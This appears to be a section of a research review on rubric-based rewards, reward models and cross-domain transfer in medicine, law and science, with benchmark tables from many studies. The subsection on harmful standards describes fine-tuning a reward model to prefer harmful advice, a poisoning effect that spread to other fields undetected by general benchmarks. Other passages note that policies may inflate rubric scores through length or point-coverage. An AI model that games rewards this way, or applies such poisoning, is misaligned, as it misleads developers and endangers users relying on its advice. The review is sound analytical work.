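In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), at a medical data company in Shanghai, try to build the standard into the reward model. They point out that guidelines vary by region and department and that priorities vary by situation. An emergency calls for a quick judgement of urgency, while a chronic disease calls for complete follow-up advice. They therefore list combinations of quality dimension, clinical scenario and medical discipline, and language models write a question, criteria and answers of varying quality for each combination. The reward model's input includes a description of one quality dimension,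 and the model learns to rank a good, a medium and a poor answer on that dimension.

A 32-billion-parameter policy trained with this reward model scored 62.7 on HealthBench and 44.7 on HealthBench Hard. The method can teach a new standard because the criteria shape the training data. If a guideline changed, however, the developer would probably need new data and retraining. A developer who uses a judge with a rubric can edit the criterion instead. Jin and colleagues did not test a changed guideline or another field, and they leave rapid guideline updates to future work.

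### Merging a reward model with a specialist

An idea from 2024 adds specialist knowledge to a reward model without further training. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) merged a general reward model with a language model trained on mathematics or programming. Both models must descend from the same pretrained model, so that each parameter in one has a counterpart in the other. The merged value is a weighted average:

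θ_merged = λ × θ_specialist + (1 − λ) × θ_reward

The main results use λ = 0.35, so a parameter that is 0.60 in the specialist and 0.20 in the reward model becomes 0.34. The last layer, which produces the score, comes unchanged from the reward model.

Merging the reward model with a mathematics model raised its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs from 68.2% to 85.2%. When the merged model chose the best of 16 answers to school mathematics problems, 40.5% of its choices were correct, compared with 35.3% for the original reward model. Merging with a programming model raised accuracy on code pairs from 78.9% to 84.3% but did not help the reward model choose better programs. Fine-tuning the reward model on a small set of mathematics comparisons raised its accuracy on the RewardBench pairs by only half a percentage point.

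Merging helps with prompts and answers that require unfamiliar knowledge, but the preferences still come from general labels. This suits mathematics, where a correct solution is good by almost any standard. In medicine, a merged model might detect a wrong dose but still give it no more weight than the original labellers did. Accuracy on safety pairs was about 44% before and after merging, which is worse than guessing. Lin and colleagues did not test medicine, law or finance, or train a policy with the merged reward.

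### General and specialist rewards in law

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of rewards in a new expert field. It contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks, which are mainly from Chinese law and range from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. About 30 models generated the answers. Legal annotators used a reference answer to help write a rubric for each task, and fixed rules or a language model scored the answers. An annotator then checked each pair, and the benchmark includes only those on which the annotator agreed with the automatic result. In a blind recheck of 5% of the pairs, annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties.

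A judge or reward model is correct if it prefers the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The highest scores all came from general models prompted as judges, led by Claude Opus 4.7 with 86.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 with 85.0% and GPT-5.5 with 83.7%. The best trained reward model scored 78.3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that general preferences hardly transfer to law.

But none of the trained reward models has more than 8 billion parameters, and the leading judges are probably far larger. Preference training looks better when models of equal size are compared. Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% as a prompted judge, while a recent Skywork reward model built on it scored 78.1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 67.4% and 70.9%. An older Skywork model built on Llama did no better than the prompted judge, so the benefit of general preference training seems small and depends on the data.

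Legal knowledge did not reliably make a model a better judge. LegalOne-8B, a specialist legal model, scored 83.5% on knowledge tasks, seven points more than Qwen3-8B, but 54.8% on writing tasks, where Qwen3-8B scored 70.6%. A reward model merged with a legal specialist could have the same weakness.

Huang and colleagues then trained two types of reward model specifically for law. They collected examination questions and other legal tasks with reference answers, and two models wrote six answers to each. GPT-5.2 scored the answers against the reference, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. This produced about 39,000 pairs, 33,000 of them from examinations, which were used to train both types. The scalar reward model outputs a score and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the generative one writes a verdict and is trained with a variant of GRPO that rewards it for choosing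 the right answer.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Prompted judge with a reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |
| Scalar reward model, 6,000 pairs | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Scalar reward model, 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Generative reward model, 6,000 pairs | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Generative reward model, 39,000 pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |

For Qwen3-8B, giving the judge a reference answer helped twice as much as the best training. For Qwen2.5-7B, a scalar reward model trained on only 6,000 pairs gained 7.2 points and outperformed the judge with a reference answer. Training can therefore help when the starting model is a poor judge, but neither type of reward model was better for both starting models. With 1,331 test pairs, sampling error alone is about two points in either direction, so the smallest differences in the table mean little.

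All this training data was legal, but it differed from the test in all three ways. Most of the training prompts were exam questions, while the test included writing long documents. Two models wrote the training answers, compared with about 30 for the test. GPT-5.2 judged the training answers by comparing them with a reference, whereas the test used annotators' rubrics and human checks. Labels from the right field may therefore still be unsuited to the task.

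Reference answers helped every judge that the researchers tested with them. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 86.9% to 91.8%, and Qwen3-14B from 77.8% to 86.1%, almost as high as Claude without a reference. A reference answer shows what the target field expects for a particular prompt, but this test probably overstates its value. The annotators used the same reference answers to write the rubrics behind the labels, so a judge given one also has part of the basis for the correct choice. The benefit was weakest in writing, where a good indictment can differ considerably from the reference, and four of the seven judges did worse with a reference.

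Asking a judge to write its own rubric before comparing the answers did not reliably help. GPT-4o improved from 74.6% to 75.9%, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 0.9 points and Kimi-K2.5 fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that self-written rubrics cover generic qualities like clarity and completeness but miss the specific legal issue.

To see whether accuracy on the benchmark matters in practice, the researchers had ten judges and reward models choose the best of four Qwen3-4B answers to each question on two other Chinese legal tests. The ten ranked in almost the same order as on the benchmark (correlation 0.98). Selection raised scores only slightly, from an average of 51.0 without it to 54.3 with Claude Opus 4.5 as the selector. The researchers did not train a policy with these rewards, so the experiment does not show whether a policy would learn to exploit them.

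### Reward benchmarks in medicine

Results from medical benchmarks conflict on how much training in the field helps. *Med-RewardBench*, by Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), has 1,026 questions about medical images, each with two answers that general practitioners compared on qualities such as accuracy and relevance. The best model, OpenAI's o1, agreed with the practitioners 68.9% of the time. Five specialist medical models scored between 51% and 58%, close to guessing. As in law, knowledge of the field did not make these models good judges, although all five date from 2023 or 2024.

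Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, a general model for text and images, on 10,000 other questions. Its score rose from 52.2% to 57.5% when it was trained to imitate a larger model's answers, and to 54.9% when it was trained to prefer those answers to a smaller model's. Neither method used clinicians' judgements. The preference labels marked which answers came from the larger model, and that is a poor substitute for a clinical standard.

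Training produced a much larger gain in *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested process reward models. These models score each step of an answer's reasoning instead of the answer as a whole. The benchmark pairs correct chains of medical reasoning with copies that contain deliberate errors, such as an invented test result or a missing safety check. Physicians reviewed the errors. The main score is the average of the F1 for finding wrong steps and the F1 for recognising correct steps.

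Qwen3-8B scored 57.5 as a prompted judge and 86.6 after training on 6,870 questions from the same project. GPT-5.4, the best prompted judge, scored 75.4. The same process created the training and test errors, so the prompts, answers and standard barely changed between training and testing, which may partly explain the difference from the legal results. The result shows that a small model can learn a well-defined checking task, but not that it would find the errors a policy makes naturally.

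Even under these favourable conditions, the trained model detected only 53% of the steps affected by a missing prerequisite and 69% of those with a missing safety check, compared with 98% of those with an altered number. In a comparison of matched training sets, including examples of missing safety checks raised detection of such errors by 20 points but also slightly increased false alarms. Developers can therefore correct some gaps by adding examples of a particular error, if they know which errors matter in the target field.

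Zheng and colleagues also tested medical process reward models on mathematics, and mathematics models on medicine, without further training. Their medical model scored 55.3 on ProcessBench, a mathematics test where the untrained model had scored 10.8, and outperformed six of nine models trained on mathematics. The best mathematics model scored 62.7 on the medical test and found only 32% of the wrong steps. One explanation is that general checks for contradictions and unsupported claims transfer to mathematics, but training on mathematics doesn't teach a model to check for medical errors such as a missed allergy.

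The starting model also matters. A medical reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.2 on the medical test, slightly higher than the Qwen version, but only 25.2 on ProcessBench. A high score in the source domain therefore does not predict successful transfer.

### Moving judges and criteria

A judge with a rubric should be easier to move to a new domain than a reward model, because the criteria state the new standard and the judge only has to recognise whether an answer meets each one. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their judge is a small classifier that reads the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B and estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. They trained the classifier on verdicts by GPT-4o and left the language model unchanged. The table compares the classifier's verdicts and total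 rubric scores with those of GPT-4o.

| Training field | Test field | Macro F1 of verdicts | Correlation of total scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Science | 0.754 | 0.720 |
| Science | Medicine | 0.718 | 0.789 |
| Medicine | Medicine | 0.782 | 0.620 |
| Medicine | Science | 0.702 | 0.580 |

The science judge's verdicts in medicine were moderately less accurate than the medical judge's, but its total scores correlated more closely with GPT-4o's. This is encouraging because the policy learns from total scores. However, GRPO depends on score differences between answers to the same prompt, and the correlation does not measure those separately.

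Answers from unfamiliar models were at least as hard for the judge as a new field. In a separate test within science, its macro F1 was 0.835 on answers from the same sources as its training data and 0.741 on answers from two other models. A policy's answers also change during training, so a judge that works well at the start may become less reliable later.

Retraining the judge is cheap. Xie and colleagues obtained GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 science answers for about $2.43, so a developer could easily do the same in medicine instead of relying on the science judge to transfer. But the retrained judge would learn GPT-4o's reading of the criteria, which physicians would still have to check. The researchers did not use the science judge to train a medical policy.

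The criteria transfer less well than the ability to apply them. In *From Cases to Criteria*, Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026) tested whether old rubrics help a model write new ones for HealthBench conversations. The old rubrics came either from RubricBench, a collection for general tasks, or from other HealthBench conversations. The researchers also propose RubricDuo, a method that links old criteria expressing the same requirement, such as staying within a budget, even when their topics differ. The table gives F1 scores for how well the generated criteria match those that physicians wrote.

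| Use of old rubrics | From general tasks | From HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Random examples | 19.2% | 23.5% |
| Rubrics for similar prompts | 17.8% | 25.5% |
| Similar criteria | 17.9% | 21.9% |
| List of quality dimensions | 16.9% | 18.8% |
| RubricDuo | 20.4% | 25.6% |

General rubrics hardly helped, and choosing the most similar ones made the match slightly worse than using none. Randomly chosen medical rubrics did better than any use of general ones. The model apparently lacked information about what physicians look for, which even an unrelated medical example can partly provide.

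General rubrics can improve comparisons between answers even if they miss most of the criteria physicians would have written. Deng and colleagues also measured how often a rubric gave a good answer a strictly higher score than a bad one. The rate was 41.4% without old rubrics, 47.9% with RubricDuo and general rubrics, and 52.0% with RubricDuo and medical ones. Physicians' own rubrics reached only 56.1%, partly because ties counted as failures.

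### When a harmful standard spreads

A reward model that learns a bad standard in one field can also apply it in fields where nobody intended a change. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned a Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice. In every pair, they labelled the plausible but harmful advice as better than the sound advice. They then tested the model on 799 new pairs from eight fields, written by a different language model so that the reward model could not rely on a familiar style.

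| Field tested | Original model | Politeness training | Harmful medical training | Harmful financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Finance | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Law | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Home safety | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| All eight fields | 0% | 10% | 88% | 98% |

The figures show how often the model scored the harmful answer higher. For the politeness training, the researchers used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and labelled the more polite one as better. This control also weakened the model's preference for sound advice, so some of the damage came from narrow training itself. But only training with harmful labels reversed the preference.

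The effect was smaller on prompts unlike the training data. On eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the medically trained version preferred the harmful answer in 17% of pairs and the financially trained version in 37%. Both are still large increases over the original model's rate of less than 1%.

In the legal experiment, by contrast, 39,000 pairs produced limited gains, probably because the task was harder. The Skywork model could already tell harmful advice from sound advice, so 1,000 labels only had to reverse its preference. Judging legal work requires distinctions that a model may not yet be able to make.

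A general benchmark would give little warning of the reversal. The overall score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8 to 78.5 after the medical training and to 79.0 after the financial training. Both scores are still above the 77.9 of an unmodified Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B. The safety score fell further, from 96.3 to 85.3 and 89.8 respectively, but a developer who saw those scores would still not expect the model to prefer harmful advice in most fields. A developer who adapts a reward model to medicine, or downloads an adapted one, would need to test it directly on pairs of sound and harmful advice, including pairs from outside medicine.

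## Whether trained models improve outside their training domain

Training a reward model to prefer harmful medical advice also made it prefer harmful legal and financial advice. Useful skills might spread in the same way. For example, a policy that learns from medical rubrics to state precise facts and answer the main question first may also give better legal advice. Papers on rubric rewards often call such gains generalisation, but they use the word for three different claims.

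| Claim | Example for a policy trained on medical conversations | Another possible reason for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts in the same field | Other medical conversations | The policy has learned the style that this kind of rubric rewards |
| New answer format in the same field | A multiple-choice medical examination | The policy has learned to state its choice clearly |
| New field | Legal or financial questions | The policy covers more points in any long answer |

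The same benchmark can be an in-domain or out-of-domain test, depending on the training data. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat HealthBench Hard as an in-domain test in *EvoRubrics* because their policies train on other HealthBench conversations. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses it as an out-of-domain test.

### New prompts in the same field

Most of the medical results described so far support only the claim about new prompts. Dai and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter policy on generated clinical tasks, and its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 14.3 to 24.6. This is a fairly strong example because the policy never trained on HealthBench conversations.

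A model that improves on one set of medical prompts can get worse on another. Ding and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models to imitate answers by DeepSeek-R1, then applied GRPO with physicians' rubrics for 4,000 HealthBench conversations. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 22.5% to 27.8% on HealthBench Hard but fell from 56.0% to 42.2% on RaR-Medicine, a set of medical questions with model-written rubrics from the Scale AI experiments. Most of that drop came from imitation, which lowered the score to 45.7% before reinforcement learning began. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on RaR-Medicine fell from 60.5% to 56.5% during imitation, then rose to 57.3% during reinforcement learning.

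### A new answer format

Multiple-choice examinations are a useful check on rubric training because longer or more complete answers do not score higher. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports results on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The trained policies' scores are averages over three runs.

| Reward | HealthBench, 4B | MedQA, 4B | GPQA-Diamond, 4B | HealthBench, 8B | MedQA, 8B | GPQA-Diamond, 8B |
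|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.1 | 65.2 | 41.1 | 31.4 | 69.0 | 42.9 |
| Weighted sum | 31.9 | 62.6 | 44.7 | 36.4 | 68.9 | 49.8 |
| ProRubric | 34.7 | 65.1 | 43.9 | 39.9 | 69.9 | 50.0 |

The researchers trained a separate policy for each field, although the paper presents these scores as a cross-domain evaluation. They tested the policy trained on medical rubrics on MedQA and the policy trained on science rubrics on GPQA-Diamond. The table therefore shows transfer to a new format but does not test transfer between fields.

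In medicine, training with the weighted-sum reward improved HealthBench scores but not MedQA examination scores. The smaller policy gained almost six points on HealthBench and lost 2.6 on MedQA, while the larger policy gained five points on HealthBench and stayed level on MedQA. ProRubric, which groups criteria so that they must be met together, avoided the loss but barely raised MedQA scores above those of the untrained models.

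The two scores diverged even more when the researchers trained the smaller model to imitate high-scoring answers. Its HealthBench score rose to 35.1, higher than with either reward, but its MedQA score fell to 59.5. These HealthBench gains are not evidence of greater medical knowledge, although a model could become better at advising patients without answering more exam questions correctly.

Science policies improved at both sizes. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the smaller policy's gain of 3.6 points is about seven questions, and the researchers warn that scores on single benchmarks vary a lot between runs. The Scale AI experiments also found a gain on this test after training on science rubrics, so chance is a less likely explanation. The fields may differ because the science training questions are reasoning problems in the same subjects as GPQA-Diamond, whereas medical consultations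 are less like exam questions. The science criteria also often require a derivation, while many medical criteria give credit for just mentioning a point.

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on much broader scientific material drawn from roughly 100,000 documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. A language model turned the documents into questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy received only the question. The judge also received the passage and the rubric, and could give partial credit on each criterion.

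On new questions from the same collection, the trained model earned 71.7% of the available points, compared with 26.1% for the untrained model and 41.8% for a version trained to imitate answers. The researchers then evaluated the trained and untrained models on four tests that use no rubric.

| Test | Questions | Untrained | Trained | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Main | 448 | 25.2% | 33.9% | 39 |
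| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 24.2% | 32.3% | 16 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 50.1% | 52.9% | 141 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 84.5% | 85.4% | 12 |

GPQA tests a new format in the same broad field as the training data, while the mathematics tests come closer to a new field. Bhattarai and colleagues report an average gain of 5.1 points over the four tests, but this average counts some questions twice because GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA Main. The GSM8K gain is small enough to be sampling error, but the gains on MATH and GPQA Main are harder to attribute to it.

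The untrained model's GPQA scores need an explanation, because guessing among four options would give 25%. If the model often failed to finish with a valid choice, training could have raised its score just by correcting that. But clearer formatting alone would not take a guessing model to 34%, so the trained model must be able to identify some correct answers. The untrained model may already have had this ability, even though its test scores did not reflect it.

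The experiment also doesn't show that rubrics caused the gain, because Bhattarai and colleagues evaluated the imitation-trained version only on the rubric questions. That version might have improved just as much on GPQA and MATH. They caution that the benchmark gains come from a single training run of the rubric policy.

### From medicine to law, finance and science

Dai and colleagues tested transfer to new fields most directly. They gave two sets of non-medical tasks to the 27-billion-parameter policies they had trained for HealthBench Professional, with no further training. PRBench Hard contains 550 finance and legal tasks, and ProfBench contains 40 report-writing tasks, ten each in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. Experts wrote the rubrics for both. The table compares the full method, which repairs rubrics and updates the instructions for writing them, with Generation Only,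 which does neither.

| Test | Untrained | Gain, Generation Only | Gain, full method | Final score, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 37.4 | +1.8 | +14.2 | 51.6 |
| PRBench Hard | 18.9 | +1.2 | +6.6 | 25.5 |
| ProfBench | 34.5 | +4.7 | +8.0 | 42.5 |

On PRBench Hard, the full method gained 7.4 points in finance and 5.6 in law. On ProfBench, it improved in all four fields, with the largest gains in chemistry (13.2 points) and consulting (11.0). In physics, the two trained policies were within 0.3 points of each other. ProfBench results cover ten tasks per field, so one or two unusually good reports could account for much of a field's gain. The PRBench Hard result therefore deserves more weight.

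Both trained policies learned from rubrics, but Generation Only gained just 1.2 points on PRBench Hard, which suggests that training on rubrics does not by itself raise scores much on other rubrics. The other policy's extra 5.3 points probably come from its better rubrics, which require specific, checkable statements. Expert rubrics in law and finance may well give points for such statements too. However, Generation Only also improved much less on the medical test, so it may simply have learned less overall.

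A second experiment suggests that much of the improvement came from general answering skills rather than greater competence in law and finance, and required little training in the field itself. Dai and colleagues also trained 9-billion-parameter policies separately for several benchmarks, using tasks generated from a general description of each one. The policy trained for PRBench gained 4.8 points on PRBench Hard, and the one trained for ProfBench gained 4.9. The larger policy gained more in both cases from medical training, though the comparison is rough because the policies differ in size.

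Using the search tool well may be one of those skills. Every model could search the web on both tests, and the policies had practised with search tools during medical training. Generation Only gained more on ProfBench than on the medical benchmark it had trained for, which would be odd if the gain came from medical expertise. Better searching could explain this, but so could chance, given the small number of tasks.

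Longer answers are another possible explanation, because neither non-medical test deducts points for length. However, training penalised answers longer than 2,000 characters. On HealthBench Professional, the full method gained 14.2 points with the length adjustment and 10.2 without it, which suggests that longer answers did not cause the medical gain. The length of legal and financial answers may have changed differently.

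Dai and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge both in medical training and on the new fields. The GPT-5.4 regrading described earlier covered only the medical answers.

### From everyday chat to medicine

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from everyday chat to medicine. It trained three policies on about 2,000 everyday chatbot queries and tested them on HealthBench Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

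Their method builds a rubric by testing each proposed criterion on two pairs of answers. For the first pair, a model writes a good answer that meets the criterion, then edits it until it no longer does. For the second, the model writes the best answer it can that fails the criterion, then edits it to meet the criterion. The method keeps the criterion only if a judge prefers the answer that meets it over the one that fails it in both pairs.

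The second pair filters out criteria that a good answer need not meet. For a question about which of four numbers is prime, one proposed criterion required two separate reasoning steps. Editing a two-step answer to violate this criterion removed its explanation, so the judge preferred the original. But an independent answer explained the choice correctly in one step, and splitting that step in two did not improve it, so the method rejected the criterion.

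The table shows how much each policy gained on HealthBench Hard, in percentage points.

| Quality | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +3.5 | +5.4 | +3.3 |
| Communication | +3.8 | +4.7 | +2.8 |
| Instruction-following | +2.2 | +2.3 | +2.1 |
| Context awareness | +1.1 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| Accuracy | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| **Average** | +2.4 | +2.8 | +2.0 |

All three policies improved, mostly in completeness and communication. Accuracy rose by half a point or less in two of them. Training on everyday chat can teach a policy to organise an answer and cover more of what the user asked, but it is unlikely to teach the right dose of a drug. Three simpler methods, which write each rubric in one pass, changed the averages by between −0.4 and +1.7 points.

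Response length probably contributed to the gains of the two Qwen2.5 policies. On AlpacaEval, which uses no rubric, the 7-billion-parameter policy's win rate rose from 27.8% to 47.1%. After a correction for length, it rose about half as much, from 29.1% to 38.5%. The correction also cut the 3-billion-parameter policy's gain by more than half, but did not shrink Qwen3-4B's. The HealthBench Hard scores are not corrected for length.

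Yang and colleagues also changed the scoring rule, raising negative scores to zero for each answer and quality before averaging. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that nearly every method otherwise scores zero on HealthBench Hard with models of 7 or 14 billion parameters, because the official average is negative before clipping. The change helps separate these models by making small gains visible, but an answer with many serious faults then counts the same as one that earns no points. A policy's worst answers could therefore become more harmful without lowering its score.

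### When training in one field makes a model worse elsewhere

Ding and colleagues also tested their medical policies on two general benchmarks. In MT-Bench, a judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 across 80 two-turn conversations. FollowBench measures how often an answer satisfies every constraint in an instruction. The table shows the models before training, after learning to imitate DeepSeek-R1's medical answers, and after one of two kinds of reinforcement learning. One kind uses the physicians' own criteria as fixed rubrics. In the adaptive kind, a second component writes new criteria at every step and is rewarded for criteria that distinguish between the policy's current answers and resemble the physicians' rubrics.

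| Policy | Stage | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 7.82 | 6.82 | 47.8% |
| 4B | Imitation | 7.50 | 6.44 | 38.8% |
| 4B | Fixed rubrics | 6.04 | 4.01 | 32.5% |
| 4B | Adaptive rubrics | 7.74 | 7.11 | 53.9% |
| 8B | Untrained | 8.04 | 7.04 | 23.9% |
| 8B | Imitation | 7.96 | 7.43 | 59.3% |
| 8B | Fixed rubrics | 7.25 | 6.63 | 58.3% |
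| 8B | Adaptive rubrics | 7.48 | 7.05 | 63.0% |

Training with fixed rubrics made the smaller policy much worse at general conversation. Its second-turn MT-Bench score fell by 2.8 points, only 0.4 of them during the imitation stage. The larger policy's MT-Bench score also fell during reinforcement learning, but by less. Its FollowBench score is hard to interpret because the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored half as high as the smaller one, which suggests a problem with answer format or set-up.

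Ding and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, in which a policy adapts too closely to its training field. Adaptive rubrics prevented nearly all of these losses in the smaller policy and also gave better medical scores. Without the physicians' rubrics, the smaller policy trained on adaptive rubrics still reached 34.0% on HealthBench Hard, but its second-turn MT-Bench score fell to 4.84 and its FollowBench score to 34.5%. The physicians' criteria seem to have kept the generated criteria from defining quality too narrowly. Each result comes from one run, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

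A developer who tested these policies only on HealthBench Hard would have seen all of them improve. The losses would matter in practice because a patient's second question often depends on the answer to the first.

### What the gains may be measuring

The table sorts the results by claim and shows the change from the untrained model. Where it gives two or three numbers, they are for policies of different sizes. The rows for physicians' fixed rubrics include the effect of the imitation stage.

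| Claim | Training | Test | Change | Rubric-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Generated clinical tasks | HealthBench Hard | +10.3 | Yes |
| New prompts | HealthBench, fixed rubrics | RaR-Medicine | −13.9, −3.2 | Yes |
| New format | Medical rubrics, weighted sum | MedQA | −2.6, about 0 | No |
| New format | Science rubrics, weighted sum | GPQA-Diamond | +3.6, +6.9 | No |
| New format | Scientific documents | GPQA Main | +8.7 | No |
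| New field | Scientific documents | MATH | +2.8 | No |
| New field | Scientific documents | GSM8K | +0.9 | No |
| New field | Generated clinical tasks | PRBench Hard | +6.6 | Yes |
| New field | Generated clinical tasks | ProfBench | +8.0 | Yes |
| New field | Everyday chat | HealthBench Hard | +2.4, +2.8, +2.0 | Yes |
| New field | HealthBench, fixed rubrics | MT-Bench, first turn (out of 10) | −1.8, −0.8 | No |

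In the table, medical training raised scores in new fields only on tests scored with a rubric. On MedQA and MT-Bench, which use no rubric, policies trained with ordinary medical rubrics stayed level or got worse. The gains on tests with known answers came from science training. Adaptive rubrics, which the table omits, are an exception, because the smaller policy trained with them improved on FollowBench and on the second turn of MT-Bench. The pattern is only suggestive, because the medical policies came from different studies and none was tested outside medicine both with and without a rubric.

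A general habit of covering more points could produce much of the pattern. Rubrics on PRBench Hard have up to 17 criteria, and if all 17 are weighted equally, a gain of 6.6 points is about one more criterion met per answer. A model could gain that by adding a relevant warning or a missing figure, even if its legal reasoning had not changed. The added material might still help a client, but the gain would reflect a useful writing skill rather than better legal judgement.

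Dai and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter policy for the MedXpertQA medical examination, using tasks generated from a description of it. The policy's score on 4,450 questions rose from 35.7% to 42.7%. This gain does not show that a policy trained for open-ended medical tasks also does better in examinations.

None of the studies trained a second policy on the same prompts with a direct rating or clinicians' preference labels instead of rubrics and then compared the two policies in a new field, so a gain there could come from the rubrics, from practice with longer answers or from reinforcement learning in general. Testing the medical policy on a legal examination with known answers would show whether it had learned anything beyond how to satisfy a rubric.

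Language models graded the open-ended answers in all of these transfer tests. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria but did not assess whether the trained models' answers had improved. This matters because rubric scores and overall judgements can move in opposite directions, as they did when judges without a rubric preferred untrained medical models.

### Predicting where training will help

If transfer depends on shared habits, a developer might be able to predict it by comparing how a policy behaves in different fields. Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *RISED* with agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. They trained a policy in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and tested it there and in three other environments involving databases, household tasks and everyday apps.

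Here the rubrics describe behaviour and do not supply the reward. A judge labels each attempt with behaviours from a fixed list of 82, such as revising a plan after a failure or repeating a failed action. Adding up the labels gives each environment a profile, a list of counts. The similarity between the training profile a and another environment's profile b is the cosine of the angle between them:

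similarity = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²)

If the policy revises its plan 30 times and repeats a failed action 10 times in training, an environment with counts of 15 and 5 has a similarity of 1, because the proportions are the same. An environment with counts of 5 and 15 has a similarity of 0.6.

Wang and colleagues compared these similarities with the improvement in each environment's own reward at 19 points during training. In the three environments that the policy had not trained in, the rank correlation was 0.60. An alternative method, which compares the directions in which each environment's data would change the policy's parameters, gave only 0.18. Profiles also identified the most improved environment at all 19 points, compared with 8 for the alternative. This second comparison included WebShop itself, where a close match and a large improvement were both likely, so the perfect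 result is weaker evidence.

The 57 measurements behind the correlation of 0.60 are also far from independent, because they come from three environments at successive stages of one training run. The correlation depended on how the researchers built the profiles. It was −0.52 with only desirable behaviours and 0.04 with only undesirable ones. With both kinds included, grouping the behaviours into 11 broad skills reduced it from 0.60 to 0.43.

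A similar profile for medicine and law might count how often answers include questions about missing facts, express uncertainty or put the main advice where it is easy to miss. It could reveal habits shared across the two fields, but fields that require the same habits can still require different knowledge. For example, an answer about a contract can include all the right questions and still cite the wrong statute.
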